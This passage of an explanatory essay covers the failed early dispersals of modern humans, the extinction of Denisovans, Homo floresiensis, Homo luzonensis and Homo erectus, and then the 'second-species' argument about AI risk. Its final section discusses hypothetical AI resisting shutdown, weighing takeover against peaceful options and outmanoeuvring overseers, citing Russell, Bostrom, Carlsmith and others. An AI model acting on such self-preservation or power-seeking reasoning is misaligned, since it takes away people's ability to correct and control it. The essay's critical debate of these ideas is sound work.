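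The age of Thorin, the Neanderthal from the same cave, raises another doubt. Radiocarbon dates him to 53,000 to 48,000 years ago, but Bossoms Mesa's team calculated an age of more than 100,000 years from his mitochondrial DNA when they left radiocarbon out of the analysis. If he were that old, either the dates or the order of the layers would be wrong. The genetic date is weaker because it depends heavily on the assumptions of the analysis. DNA from the child's tooth would do far more to settle the matter.

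### Pioneers who left few descendants

Some modern human groups still failed to last after the final expansion out of Africa. Like the man from Oase, the people of Zlatý kůň and Ranis have no known living descendants. The people of Bacho Kiro left no visible genetic trace in living Europeans, but Mateja Hajdinjak and colleagues found in 2021 that they were related to the ancestors of living East Asians. The study also found that a related population contributed some ancestry to a modern human who lived in Belgium about 35,000 years ago.

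Neanderthals need not have defeated any of these groups. Later modern humans could have displaced them, or a bad winter could have wiped them out. However, the Ranis study cites chemical evidence that early modern humans in Europe lived through extremely cold periods.

Pioneers can easily fail even with an advantage. Suppose Neanderthal women raise one daughter each on average and modern human women raise 1.037, about the difference needed for replacement over 7,000 years. The number of daughters each woman raises varies by chance. The table shows how often all of a group's female lines would die out.

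| Women in the founding group | Average of 1.037 daughters each | Average of 1.5 daughters each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 42% |
| 10 | 48% | 0.02% |
| 25 | 16% | almost never |
| 50 | 3% | almost never |

A group with ten women and a small advantage would die out about half the time. The real risk would be higher, because a single flood or failed hunt can kill a whole band and small groups soon run out of unrelated partners. So a few lost bands are not evidence against a small advantage, though they are evidence against a large one unless something else, such as the cold, cancelled it out.

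### A wider range of habitats

Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues (2025), in *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, studied what changed within Africa before the expansion that lasted. They compiled records of 479 layers from archaeological sites, dated to between 120,000 and 14,000 years ago, and used climate simulations to reconstruct the temperature, rainfall and vegetation at each place and time.

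They then compared two statistical models. In one, people always prefer the same conditions and move only when the climate changes. In the other, their preferences can change. Younger sites survive better, so the team drew 100 samples with sites spread evenly over time and tested both models on each. The model with changing preferences did better on 91 of the samples.

From about 70,000 years ago, people increasingly used the forests of West and Central Africa and the deserts of North Africa. They coped with sparser vegetation and bigger differences between summer and winter temperatures. The trend peaked about 50,000 years ago, just as the successful expansion began. The team infers that the people who left Africa then could adapt to unfamiliar country in a way earlier migrants could not.

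The timing is impressive, but the study covers only Africa and doesn't compare modern humans with Neanderthals, who lived from Gibraltar to Siberia and were not habitat specialists. Sampling evenly over time also doesn't correct for regions where archaeologists have dug little, such as rainforests. In 2025 Eslem Ben Arous and colleagues dated stone tools from a rainforest site in Côte d'Ivoire to about 150,000 years ago, so at least some people lived in wet forest long before the expansion.

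The wider range also needs explaining. Hallett and colleagues mention burning vegetation, storing water and eating a broader diet as possible contributors, and suspect that these changes came from a few local cultures rather than the whole continent. They don't think one invention or a sudden gain in intelligence made the difference. Complex weapons and signs of symbolic behaviour are much older in Africa, and the tools of northeast Africa and the Near East from around 60,000 years ago are unremarkable.

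### What the six explanations predict

Differences in population size explain the early failures well. Small parties of migrants would usually lose to a settled population, and the outcome would change once more people came. *A dispersal of Homo sapiens from southern to eastern Africa* places the first major population growth in eastern Africa at about 70,000 to 60,000 years ago, which fits this explanation. Kolodny and Feldman's model, which gives neither group an advantage, also predicts that modern humans should have lost territory now and then, as they did in the Near East and perhaps at Mandrin. But nobody can count the people in any of these migrations, and Hallett's team warns that living in more habitats doesn't necessarily mean a larger population.

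Better thinking is a poor explanation for why modern humans displaced Neanderthals only later if they always had it. The explanation is more plausible if the decisive change came late, and modern human brains may have reached their present shape only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. But the ancestors of the Khoe-San had largely separated from those of other living people well before 100,000 years ago, and the Khoe-San think as well as anyone, so a late genetic change would have had to spread to them too. More contact between African groups could have spread it, but that contact could have spread skills much faster.

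The case for networks and accumulated skill fits the timing more easily, since culture can change while brains stay the same. If it is right, early modern humans should have lived much as Neanderthals did, and at Skhul and Qafzeh they did. In the study of the southern African dispersal, mitochondrial DNA indicates that people moved from southern to eastern Africa soon after 70,000 years ago, when a humid climate linked the two regions. They may have started the change by bringing ornaments and complex tools that their ancestors had developed on the southern coast. But mitochondrial DNA traces only maternal ancestry, so it can't show whether they brought this technology, and at Üçağızlı II modern humans took over a cave without introducing a new toolkit.

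Climate explains modern humans' first retreat better than their later success. Wet phases made the Sahara and Arabia passable, most notably about 125,000 years ago, and *Environmental conditions associated with initial northern expansion of anatomically modern humans* describes how shifts in climate might have opened these routes more than once. But the ice age was still going on when modern humans returned to the Near East, and some of them soon moved on into central Europe, so either they had learned to live with cold or the Neanderthals had become weaker.

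The hypothesis that the larger group absorbs the smaller one best predicts the outcome of the earliest contacts. If it is right, the first modern humans in Neanderthal territory should survive mainly as a small share of Neanderthal DNA, which is what geneticists find. The same process should have absorbed the Neanderthals once modern humans outnumbered them. The last Neanderthals should then have had more modern human DNA than their ancestors, but the evidence fits this prediction less well.

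If modern humans replaced Neanderthals by killing them, there should have been no delay unless they first had to acquire better weapons or begin fighting in larger groups. Their complex weapons seem too old to explain the delay. Disease explains it better, since Greenbaum and colleagues designed their model to produce a long standstill in the Near East followed by a breakthrough. The early interbreeding also fits, because resistance would have spread that way. But the model has a fixed boundary between the two populations, whereas the real boundary moved back and forth, and resistance to disease did not keep the pioneers at Ranis from dying out.

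## What happened to the other human species in Asia

If modern humans had an advantage that worked everywhere, other archaic humans should also have disappeared soon after modern humans reached them. At least four other groups lived in Asia in the last 150,000 years. The Denisovans' disappearance looks most like the Neanderthals', since they survived until about 45,000 years ago and had children with modern humans. *Homo erectus* was probably gone from Java long before modern humans arrived. *Homo floresiensis* vanished from the cave where its fossils were found around the time of a severe drought, an eruption and the arrival of modern humans. Almost nothing is known about how *Homo luzonensis* disappeared.

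Khan writes that the Neanderthals, the Denisovans and the two small island species disappeared within about 10,000 years of each other. That could be right, but the youngest dated bones of these four groups range from about 67,000 to 40,000 years old.

### When modern humans arrived

The most secure early fossils of modern humans in China are the remains from Tianyuan Cave near Beijing, which are 40,800 to 38,100 years old, according to *New Late Pleistocene age for the Homo sapiens skeleton from Liujiang*. Researchers have claimed that modern human fossils from several Chinese caves are 120,000 to 70,000 years old, but critics dispute the dates or doubt that the fossils are the same age as the dated sediment. The Liujiang skeleton was once part of this older group but has been redated to about 33,000 to 23,000 years ago.

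Farther south, the early claims are harder to dismiss. In 2023 excavators dated modern human bones from Tam Pa Ling, a cave in northern Laos, to between 86,000 and 68,000 years ago. In 2024 archaeologists reported a painted scene on Sulawesi at least 51,200 years old, and in January 2026 a hand stencil on a neighbouring island at least 67,800 years old. Both ages come from dating mineral crusts over the paint, which may seem older than they are, as with the Spanish cave paintings. Nobody has found the painters' bones. *Disentangling isolated dental remains of Asian Pleistocene hominins and pongines* accepts that people had reached Australia by 65,000 years ago.

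These early people can't have been the main ancestors of anyone living there now. Aboriginal Australians, like everyone else outside Africa, have Neanderthal DNA from the interbreeding that began about 50,000 years ago, so most of their ancestors arrived after that. Evidence from Timor, one of the last islands before Australia, also favours a later arrival. *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4‐3 Southern Dispersal* reports that one rock shelter there has no sign of people in sediment from 62,000 to 52,000 years ago, and that several sites on the island have tools from about 44,000 years ago.

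If the early dates are right, modern humans lived in Asia alongside archaic humans for 20,000 years or more without replacing them, much as they did in the Near East. Otherwise, modern humans arrived only about 50,000 years ago, and some archaic groups may never have met them.

### Which fossils are Denisovan

To work out when the Denisovans died out, researchers first have to recognise their bones. A skull from Harbin in northeastern China made them much easier to recognise. The geneticist Qiaomei Fu looked for DNA in its teeth and in the dense bone near the inner ear, where DNA lasts longest, and found none. She then tried proteins. *The proteome of the late Middle Pleistocene Harbin individual* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports 95 proteins from the skull. Four are known to differ between Denisovans and other humans, according to National Geographic, and in three of these the skull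 had a Denisovan variant.

Fu's team also recovered mitochondrial DNA from hardened plaque on a tooth. According to Zimmer (2025), this DNA belongs to the same branch as that of the oldest Denisovans from Denisova Cave, who lived about 200,000 years ago. The identification is convincing because the proteins and the DNA agree, and it gave researchers a nearly complete Denisovan skull to compare with other fossils. *Xujiayao Denisovan Fossils* describes how researchers have since argued from anatomy that most Chinese fossils of similar age are Denisovan, though few of these have been tested for proteins.

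Some fossils have not been matched to a known human group. *Denisovans in Southern China and One Tooth That Won’t Fit* (2026) describes four teeth from two caves in subtropical Guangxi. Two match Denisovans. The other two, at least 100,800 years old, probably came from one man, and one of them has a protein variant otherwise known only from Chinese teeth assigned to *Homo erectus*. The discoverers call him an "unresolved archaic *Homo*". The evidence comes from just three protein positions, so he may turn out to belong to a known group. If not, another kind of human disappeared from China at an unknown date.

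### The last Denisovans

The Harbin skull is at least 146,000 years old, so it can't show when the Denisovans died out. Three places have later evidence.

Hawks's *Legs of the last Denisovans* dates the last Denisovan DNA in the sediment of Denisova Cave to between 51,000 and 45,000 years ago. Modern humans first appear in the sediment at about the same time. The two groups could have met there, or the cave could have been empty for centuries between them.

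Baishiya Karst Cave, 3,280 metres up on the Tibetan Plateau, may have yielded the youngest known Denisovan remains. *Middle and Late Pleistocene Denisovan subsistence at Baishiya Karst Cave* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a Denisovan rib from a layer 48,000 to 32,000 years old. The researchers did not date the rib itself, so it could have come from an older layer. To check, they measured a chemical change that builds up in collagen with age, and found that the rib had changed about as much as other bones from the same layer. But average values were almost the same in the two layers beneath, the upper of which dates back to around 60,000 years ago, so the test can't rule out that the rib is some 10,000 years older than its layer. Sediment from the same layer also contains Denisovan DNA, but the researchers who found it suggested that older sediment might have been mixed in.

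The best late date for Denisovans comes from the sea floor between Taiwan and the Penghu Islands, where trawlers have brought up thousands of animal bones. Proteins identify a jaw from there as Denisovan, but *A male Denisovan mandible from Pleistocene Taiwan* (2025) could date it only to either 70,000–10,000 or 190,000–130,000 years ago. *Denisovan leg bones from Taiwan reveal large body size* (Kaifu, Chang and colleagues, August 2026) used proteins to identify a thigh bone and a shin bone as Denisovan too. Radiocarbon dating puts the shin bone between 45,575 and 44,522 years ago.

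An earlier uranium date put the same bone at more than 160,000 years old. Hawks thinks the radiocarbon date is right because the laboratory measured purified collagen. He wonders how many other uranium dates for East Asian fossils, including Harbin's, are just as wrong. But a bone more than 160,000 years old would have no carbon-14 left, so contamination with only about 0.5% modern carbon would make it look 45,000 years old. Two animal bones from the same sea floor gave slightly younger dates, which could mean either that all three dates are sound or that the same contaminant affected them all.

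Living people's DNA supports the later date. *Jomon genomics reveal cold adaptation in Upper Paleolithic hunter-gatherers of eastern Eurasia* finds that East Asians inherited some Denisovan DNA after their ancestors had separated from those of Papuans. Both peoples share Neanderthal DNA inherited about 50,000 years ago, so their ancestors probably separated after that. Some Denisovans must still have been alive after the separation.

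The two Denisovan teeth from Guangxi have minimum ages of 43,000 and 105,000 years, so the younger tooth could be far older than 43,000 years. *Ancient Fossils Reveal a Mysterious Human Lineage in Southern China* (Cassella, 2026) presents these figures as a single age range, which can make the teeth seem more helpful than they are.

### Why the Denisovans may have disappeared

Nobody has good evidence of why the Denisovans disappeared. A single drought or cold phase is unlikely to have killed them off, because they lived in so many places. According to Hawks, their known sites range from 23° to 51° north, a wider span than the Neanderthals'. They hunted on the Tibetan Plateau and in the subtropics, so it is also hard to argue that modern humans replaced them simply because modern humans could live in more habitats. The sites span more than 100,000 years, though, so Denisovans may never have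 lived in all these places at once.

Homo sapiens and Denisovans plausibly competed for food. Nitrogen in the Penghu shin bone indicates a diet rich in meat from large mammals, much like the Neanderthals'. Denisovans were also capable hunters. *Los denisovanos se multiplican* (robertosaezm, 2026) describes butchered deer, buffalo and gaur, a kind of wild ox, at Bianfu Cave in southwestern China. Many of the animals were in their prime. The people there mostly made simple stone tools, which evidently worked well enough for a very long time.

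Denisovan groups also replaced each other. *A high-coverage genome from a 200,000-year-old Denisovan* reconstructs the DNA of a man from a small group at Denisova Cave. Other Denisovans later replaced his group, long before the final expansion of modern humans. Local groups could therefore disappear without modern humans being involved, although at that time there were still other Denisovans to take their place.

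Researchers could learn much more about how the Denisovans disappeared if they recovered a genome from the Penghu shin bone. Kaifu and colleagues noticed that the thigh bone has a strong ridge along the back, as in later modern humans, and suggest that Denisovans either lived in a similar way or had inherited modern human DNA. Geneticists could check a genome from the shin bone for long segments of modern human DNA. Finding them would make this individual the first archaic human known to have had a recent modern human ancestor.

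### Homo floresiensis

The *Homo floresiensis* bones from Liang Bua cave on Flores are between 100,000 and 60,000 years old, and the latest tools that excavators attribute to the species are about 50,000 years old. When the excavators described the species in 2004, they thought it had survived until about 18,000 years ago, which would have meant sharing the island with modern humans for some 30,000 years. They had unknowingly dated the bones using material from younger sediment, which had filled a space where erosion had cut away part of the old deposit. They corrected the date in 2016.

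Modern humans probably reached the cave soon afterwards. *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4‐3 Southern Dispersal* reports that toolmakers there switched from a volcanic stone to finer-grained chert between 50,000 and 47,000 years ago, and links the change to the arrival of *Homo sapiens*. The pygmy elephant *Stegodon* and a giant stork disappeared around the same time.

Flores had already become much drier. *Onset of summer aridification and the decline of Homo floresiensis* (Gagan, Ayliffe and colleagues, 2025) uses stalagmites to reconstruct rainfall and tooth enamel to identify the water *Stegodon* drank. According to The Debrief, the island began to dry out about 76,000 years ago, and the worst drought lasted from 61,000 to 55,000 years ago. Mike Gagan told EarthSky that summer rainfall fell to about half its modern level and that rivers ran dry for part of the year.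 *Stegodon* depended on river water, and its numbers fell. *Homo floresiensis* hunted *Stegodon*, so it would have lost both water and prey.

The timing fits the last bones well. But hominins had lived on Flores for at least a million years, so they must have survived many dry periods. *Early evolution of small body size in Homo floresiensis* finds that they had been small for about 700,000 years. *Direct dating of Pleistocene stegodon from Timor Island, East Nusa Tenggara* notes that *Stegodon* had survived earlier climate changes at Liang Bua, and mentions a volcanic eruption as another possible cause of its extinction there. On Timor, by contrast, *Stegodon* seems to have died out long before any people arrived.

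A longer rainfall record could show whether this drought was worse than the ones *Homo floresiensis* had survived, but the evidence would still come from only one cave. Its inhabitants may have followed the water elsewhere on the island and died out thousands of years later, perhaps after meeting modern humans on the coast. If the two groups met, they left no known shared descendants. In 2018 geneticists studied people living near Liang Bua and found Neanderthal and Denisovan DNA, but none from a more distant relative such as *Homo floresiensis*.

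### Homo luzonensis

The evidence for *Homo luzonensis* is a handful of teeth and bones from Callao Cave. *A Late Pleistocene archaic human tooth from Gua Dagang (Trader’s Cave)* dates them to about 66,700 years ago. The species could have died out at any time after that.

Researchers had provisionally assigned one of the *Homo luzonensis* foot bones to a small *Homo sapiens* before anyone described the new species. There are too few remains to trace a decline, reconstruct the diet or determine what the last members of the species died of. Older stone tools show that some kind of human had reached Luzon by about 709,000 years ago, but not whether *Homo luzonensis* descended from their makers. Modern humans could have met the species if the earliest dates for their arrival in the region are right, or if the species survived long after the individuals whose bones have been found.

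### Homo erectus

*Homo erectus* on Java is the clearest case of a human species that disappeared without any involvement from modern humans. Its last dated remains, from Ngandong on the Solo River, are 117,000 to 108,000 years old. Fossils from the sea floor of the Madura Strait date to about 162,000 and 119,000 years ago, with a margin of 27,000 years on the younger date. Even the youngest age within that margin, 92,000 years, is older than the oldest date for Tam Pa Ling. The most likely cause of the extinction is habitat change, since rainforest replaced much of Java's open woodland at about this time.

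This conclusion is fairly recent. *The Age of the 20 Meter Solo River Terrace, Java, Indonesia* describes how researchers had dated animal teeth from Ngandong and concluded that the human remains might be only 50,000 to 35,000 years old. Those dates made *Homo erectus* look like another species that modern humans had met and perhaps replaced. Newer, older dates for the same bones suggest that the two species never met.

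The date when *Homo erectus* disappeared from mainland China also depends on which fossils count as *Homo erectus*. Nature Asia's *Ancient teeth hint at interactions between archaic humans* (2026) reports that six *Homo erectus* individuals from about 400,000 years ago shared a protein variant with later Denisovans, possibly because the two groups had interbred. Hawks thinks some of these individuals were Denisovans. If so, *Homo erectus* may have disappeared from China even earlier than researchers believed.

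### Did climate end them all?

In 2020 Pasquale Raia and colleagues looked for a common cause of the extinctions of several human species. They combined some 2,750 archaeological records with simulations of past climate to estimate the temperature, rainfall and plant growth that each of six *Homo* species could tolerate. They estimated that *Homo erectus*, *Homo heidelbergensis* and the Neanderthals each lost a large part of their suitable land just before they went extinct. They thought competition with *Homo sapiens* had made matters worse for the Neanderthals.

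This is reasonable evidence that climate mattered, but three extinctions are a small sample, and one of them may not have happened. Many researchers doubt that *Homo heidelbergensis* was a single species, and some of its populations may have evolved into later humans instead of dying out. The study left out Denisovans and the two island species because they have too few sites for such an analysis. A later study found that the area with a climate suitable for Neanderthals had been about as small three times before.

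Broader comparisons also leave the cause open. *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins* finds that *Homo* species died out at a higher rate when fewer *Homo* species existed, the opposite of what biologists expect for vertebrates. It says that either repeated replacement or bursts of climate change could explain this. *The archaeology of climate change* suggests, as one of several possible links to climate, that Neanderthals and Denisovans died out about 47,000 years ago, at the end of a cold phase. But Neanderthals survived for about 7,000 years longer, and the Penghu date suggests that Denisovans also survived past 47,000 years ago.

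### Why similar dates are weak evidence

Suppose the last archaic layer at a site and the first modern human layer have exactly the same date, each with a standard error of 3,000 years. The standard error of the difference between them is 3,000 × √2, or about 4,200 years. The dates would then be consistent with the groups overlapping for 8,000 years, or with the site being empty for 8,000 years, which is nearly 300 generations.

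A group's most recent known bone also almost never comes from its last survivor. At Bianfu, researchers searched more than 60,000 bone fragments and found three human ones. If a group left one datable find every 10,000 years on average, it would have about a 14% chance of surviving more than 20,000 years after its last known trace. Modern humans likewise arrived before the date of their oldest known bones, so two groups may have met even if there is a short gap between their known dates.

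Some disappearances will seem to match the arrival of modern humans by chance. If a group died out at a random time in the last 120,000 years and its end can be dated only to within a 20,000-year range, that range has about a 29% chance (35,000 ÷ 120,000) of overlapping with the spread of modern humans through Asia, assuming they spread between 55,000 and 40,000 years ago. With four such groups, there is a 75% chance that at least one would seem to have disappeared as modern humans arrived.

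The longer a species had survived, the less likely it is that its disappearance would fall close to the arrival of modern humans by chance, as with the Neanderthals. Small-bodied humans lived on Flores for some 700,000 years, and their last known bones are only about 13,000 years older than the first signs of modern humans at Liang Bua. If they had been equally likely to disappear at any time, the chance of their disappearing so close to that arrival would be about 2%. But the drought coincides even more closely with the last bones, so we can't tell from the timing whether the drought or modern humans were responsible.

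| | Group | Last dated evidence, years ago | Earliest modern humans nearby, years ago | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contact shown** | Denisovans | About 45,000; possibly as late as 32,000 | 51,000–45,000 at Denisova Cave; about 40,000 in northern China | Unknown; competition is plausible |
| **Contact possible** | *Homo floresiensis* | Bones 60,000; tools 50,000 | 50,000–47,000 on Flores; possibly 67,800 near Sulawesi | Drought, an eruption, modern humans |
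| **Contact possible** | *Homo luzonensis* | About 66,700 | Possibly 73,000–63,000 in island Southeast Asia | Unknown |
| **Contact possible** | Unidentified humans in Guangxi | At least 100,800 | About 40,000 in northern China; earlier claims disputed | Unknown |
| **Probably gone before contact** | *Homo erectus* on Java | 117,000–108,000 | Possibly 86,000–68,000 in Laos | Loss of open woodland |

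## How the fate of Neanderthals and apes is used to argue about AI

People who worry about advanced AI often use the history of modern humans, who were once the newcomers, as a warning. Their *second-species argument* is that AI more capable than people would have the kind of power over us that we have over other species. The usual examples are Neanderthals, who are extinct, and the great apes, which survive in forests that people could cut down.

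The comparison is common in public debate. According to Fortune (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Wall Street Journal that building much smarter machines with their own preservation goals is "like creating a competitor to humanity that is smarter than us". *A new species prepares to be born*, an article on The Day, a news site for schools, opens with Neanderthals who wake up one day to find strangers among them, "just a few degrees smarter". In reality, Homo sapiens replaced Neanderthals over thousands of years, and nobody has shown that the newcomers were smarter.

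### The argument step by step

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (existential risk) sets out the argument in three steps. First, humans control the world, and have driven other species extinct, mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities. Second, if another "species" with better abilities appeared, humans would lose control of the future, which would lose most of its value. Third, AI will be such a species.

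The middle step combines two claims, that we would lose control to AIs and that the future would then lose its value. We could lose control to AIs that cared about us and still live well, so the future loses its value only if the AIs want something we would think worthless. We might learn from the history of other species who ends up in control, but we can't learn from it what AIs would want.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo separates these claims in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental task a person can. He defends four premises:

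1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with ours.
4. They will gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo claims only that there is a significant chance all this will happen unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. In his conclusion, he is most confident in the first premise, then the fourth, the third and the second, assuming in each case that the lower-numbered premises are true. He gives no figures there, but if each premise were 80% likely given the earlier ones, all four together would be only 41% likely. At 90% each, they would be 66% likely.

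The fate of Neanderthals and apes supports the fourth premise at most. Modern humans evolved to look after themselves and their children, and nobody designed or trained them. Ngo accepts that human success depended on both intelligence and "our relentless drive to survive and thrive", and that his arguments about AI goals may treat machines too much like people.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), argues that machines would acquire such a drive anyway. A machine can't achieve its objective, whatever that is, if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on. This argument is convincing for a machine that pursues one fixed objective regardless of the consequences, which is the design Russell wants to replace. Whether it applies to a particular AI depends on how people train it, which we can't learn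 from fossils.

In a 2015 talk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used Neanderthals to answer people who think we could simply switch off a dangerous AI. AI Impacts quotes him asking why "haven't the chimpanzees flicked the off switch to humanity, or the Neanderthals?" He answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent machine would do this much better. Russell agrees, and compares pulling the plug to beating AlphaGo, a champion Go-playing program, "just by putting stones on the right squares".

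Neanderthals are a poor example of a species being outwitted by a rival it tried to stop, because no archaeological find suggests that this happened to them. Bostrom says that they "certainly had reasons" to stop us, but if their numbers fell slowly enough, they may never have known that they did. If anything, their case suggests that a population can disappear without ever seeing a reason to stop its rival. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) raises a similar concern when it describes people gradually giving up critical thinking to machines.

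The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) gives the shortest version of the argument. His premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and his conclusion is "That's scary." He also puts it as "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." He calls the argument "very far from airtight logic" but likes it as a way to make the danger vivid.

Ngo makes a similar case for caution with an analogy from Russell. If a message from space announced that aliens would land within the next century, we might doubt the message or that the aliens were hostile, but it would still be foolish not to prepare. The second-species argument is much more persuasive as a reason to pay attention than as a prediction.

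### What the great apes add

Russell calls his version the *gorilla problem*. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he defines it as the problem of "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. He writes in the article that chimpanzees and many other species "survive only because we deign to allow it".

Gorillas still exist, but people decide how much forest they have, whether anyone may hunt them and how much money goes to their protection. Even a thriving gorilla population depends on these decisions and can't influence them. Gorillas have lost control over their future but survived, whereas Neanderthals lost control and died out. An argument that AI will take control therefore needs a further step to show that AI will kill everyone.

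Public estimates of the danger often blur this difference. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people who give odds of "doom" mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. It reports figures of about 20% from Elon Musk, 10–20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose figure is for a catastrophic outcome. These similar figures may refer to different outcomes. Someone who thought that AI had a 40% chance of taking control, and a 50% chance of then killing everyone, could honestly answer either 40% or 20%.

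Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives the book's central claim as "the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that we lose control of it". The book's title makes the stronger claim that everyone would die, which its online supplement defends using examples of other animals.

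One page there, *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, argues that "what horses remain, remain because we like them." After cars replaced them, the number of horses fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910. Some survived because they were still useful and others because people were fond of them. Yudkowsky and Soares think people couldn't stay useful to a superintelligent AI, which would find better uses for the matter and energy in our bodies. They think we would survive only if it cared about us in particular.

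They don't expect AI to care about us the way conservationists care about nature. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy* calls the human drive to protect nature "spotty at best", since people campaign to save pandas but neglect the giant earwig. An AI that did want to preserve us might also want to improve us. Many people would happily alter the flies whose larvae eat their way out of living animals, and an AI might likewise breed humans who never felt lonely and never made music.

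*Will AI find us useful to keep around?* adds that in far more scenarios the AI does something other than build a flourishing human civilisation. But we can't infer how likely the bad scenarios are from how many there are. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith borrows the researcher Ben Garfinkel's reply that most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but carmakers still build cars that work. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether AI developers can choose an AI's motives precisely enough. Yudkowsky and Soares think they can't, at least if they race ahead as fast as possible. This is a question about engineering, so comparisons with horses and pandas can't settle it.

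Monkeys are an awkward case for both sides. Transformer's *Book Review* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't convincingly explain why humans keep monkeys around when we might be better off without them. A reader replied beneath the review that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species, and that people have valued timber and farmland more than monkeys. This is a good reply to anyone who takes monkeys' survival as a sign of human kindness. Many primates are in danger even though hardly anybody wants them dead, so an AI wouldn't need to hate us to do us great harm. But most primate species are still alive, and some people work hard to protect them. Primates are good evidence that a less capable species loses control of its fate, but much weaker evidence that it dies out.

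### Whether intelligence explains human dominance

Critics also dispute the first step, that people dominate other animals because of their cognitive abilities. AI Impacts notes that "cognitive abilities" is a broad term. Calculators, for example, are better at arithmetic than any human but don't dominate us. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless.

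Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than we do. By Kelly's reasoning, humans would then not be smarter than chimpanzees, which is "cold comfort to the chimpanzees". The reply is sound, but it doesn't specify which abilities matter. Ngo is more careful and refers only to the tasks by which people gain and keep control. These presumably include persuasion, planning, organising large groups and developing technology. An AI could be superhuman at mathematics without surpassing people at every one of these tasks.

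Intelligence also doesn't seem to bring dominance among other animals. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but haven't dominated them in any obvious sense. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) cites a 2016 study which found that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters. He also notes that horseshoe crabs have lasted for 450 million years without much of a brain. When an asteroid killed off the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago, he writes, small bodies, varied diets and burrows helped animals survive, and intelligence made no visible difference.

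Klotz also presents evidence on the other side. Birds with relatively large brains are less likely to die in a given period, and the human population has grown from perhaps a few hundred thousand people 70,000 years ago to more than eight billion. He doesn't find his own argument reassuring. He thinks general intelligence creates new threats to whoever has it, so even an AI with good goals would be dangerous.

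This evidence mostly fails as an objection to the second-species argument, because it concerns how long species last rather than which one prevails when two want the same thing. Elephants and moths want almost none of the same things, so *a* would be close to zero in the competition equations. Horseshoe crabs have outlasted nearly all other species, yet people now catch them for bait and for their blood. The finding about large-brained mammals may even support the second-species argument, since the main threat to many of these clever animals is a more capable species, humans. Klotz attributes their vulnerability to slow breeding, which wouldn't hold back software that anyone can copy.

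A more serious objection is that human dominance comes from culture. A lone human in a forest isn't much more formidable than a chimpanzee. People control the world because they can draw on tools, writing and institutions that nobody could invent alone. Vinding, in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018), argues that writers on AI often confuse cognitive ability with the ability to achieve goals. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more electricity. Many machines already reach 15 to 40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so nobody could double their efficiency more than once or twice.

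Defenders of the argument answer that AIs can have culture too. Ngo expects AGIs to copy themselves, learn from each other and improve their own designs on the way to superintelligence. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane point out that much human knowledge is lost when people die, whereas AIs can duplicate and share what they learn immediately. In Henrich's model of how groups keep skills, perfect copying would reduce the loss α to zero. The smallest pool that can maintain a skill would then be e^(−0.577), or about 0.56 learners, so a single machine could keep any skill indefinitely. AIs also start with much of human culture because they learn from what people have written, which chimpanzees cannot do.

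This answers the part of the objection about knowledge, but not the part about physical things. Vinding finds it hard to imagine AIs taking control of power stations and factories that millions of people run together. His point about efficiency is less relevant, because newcomers can take over without better technology, as modern humans did at Üçağızlı II.

The culture objection is also less reassuring than it seems. If modern humans replaced Neanderthals because they had wider networks and more accumulated skill, then individual intelligence wasn't decisive, and AI Impacts' first step is wrong about that case. But the Neanderthals still disappeared, so people assessing AI risk would then need to watch how well large numbers of AIs work together and how much of the economy they run, rather than how clever any one of them is.

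### An exchange about Neanderthals

The most direct argument over whether Neanderthals are a precedent took place in July 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can. It began in the comments on Carlsmith's post about power-seeking. Carlsmith argues that an AI would try to take over only if it judged its best plan for doing so to be better than its best peaceful alternative. He says the usual arguments for AI risk assume that the AI could take over very easily and in many ways. If it might fail, it has to weigh what it would lose by failing against what it could get peacefully.

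Matthew Barnett, a frequent critic of these arguments, replied that peaceful alternatives would usually win, because war is expensive and an AI that lost could expect to be shut down. It could instead get rich legally by selling its services. He also argued that AIs wouldn't all unite against all humans, so a future war would more likely have AIs and people on both sides. He added that many powerful people already don't share his values, and they haven't violently overpowered him.

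Erich Grunewald answered that violence between modern humans and Neanderthals was also damaging and risky, that trade might have been better for both sides, and that no single human was in charge. Neanderthals still went extinct, in his view largely because of what modern humans did. He added that AIs might compete with us for land and energy, outnumber us, and multiply faster than we do. He didn't consider the analogy perfect or conclusive.

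Barnett then separated two claims. The first, which he called clearly true, is that when two populations live side by side, "sometimes the less intelligent population dies out" because of competition and violence. The second is that this happens by default unless the more intelligent population shares the other's values. He rejected this claim, which he thought was popular among effective altruists and had much bigger consequences for policy.

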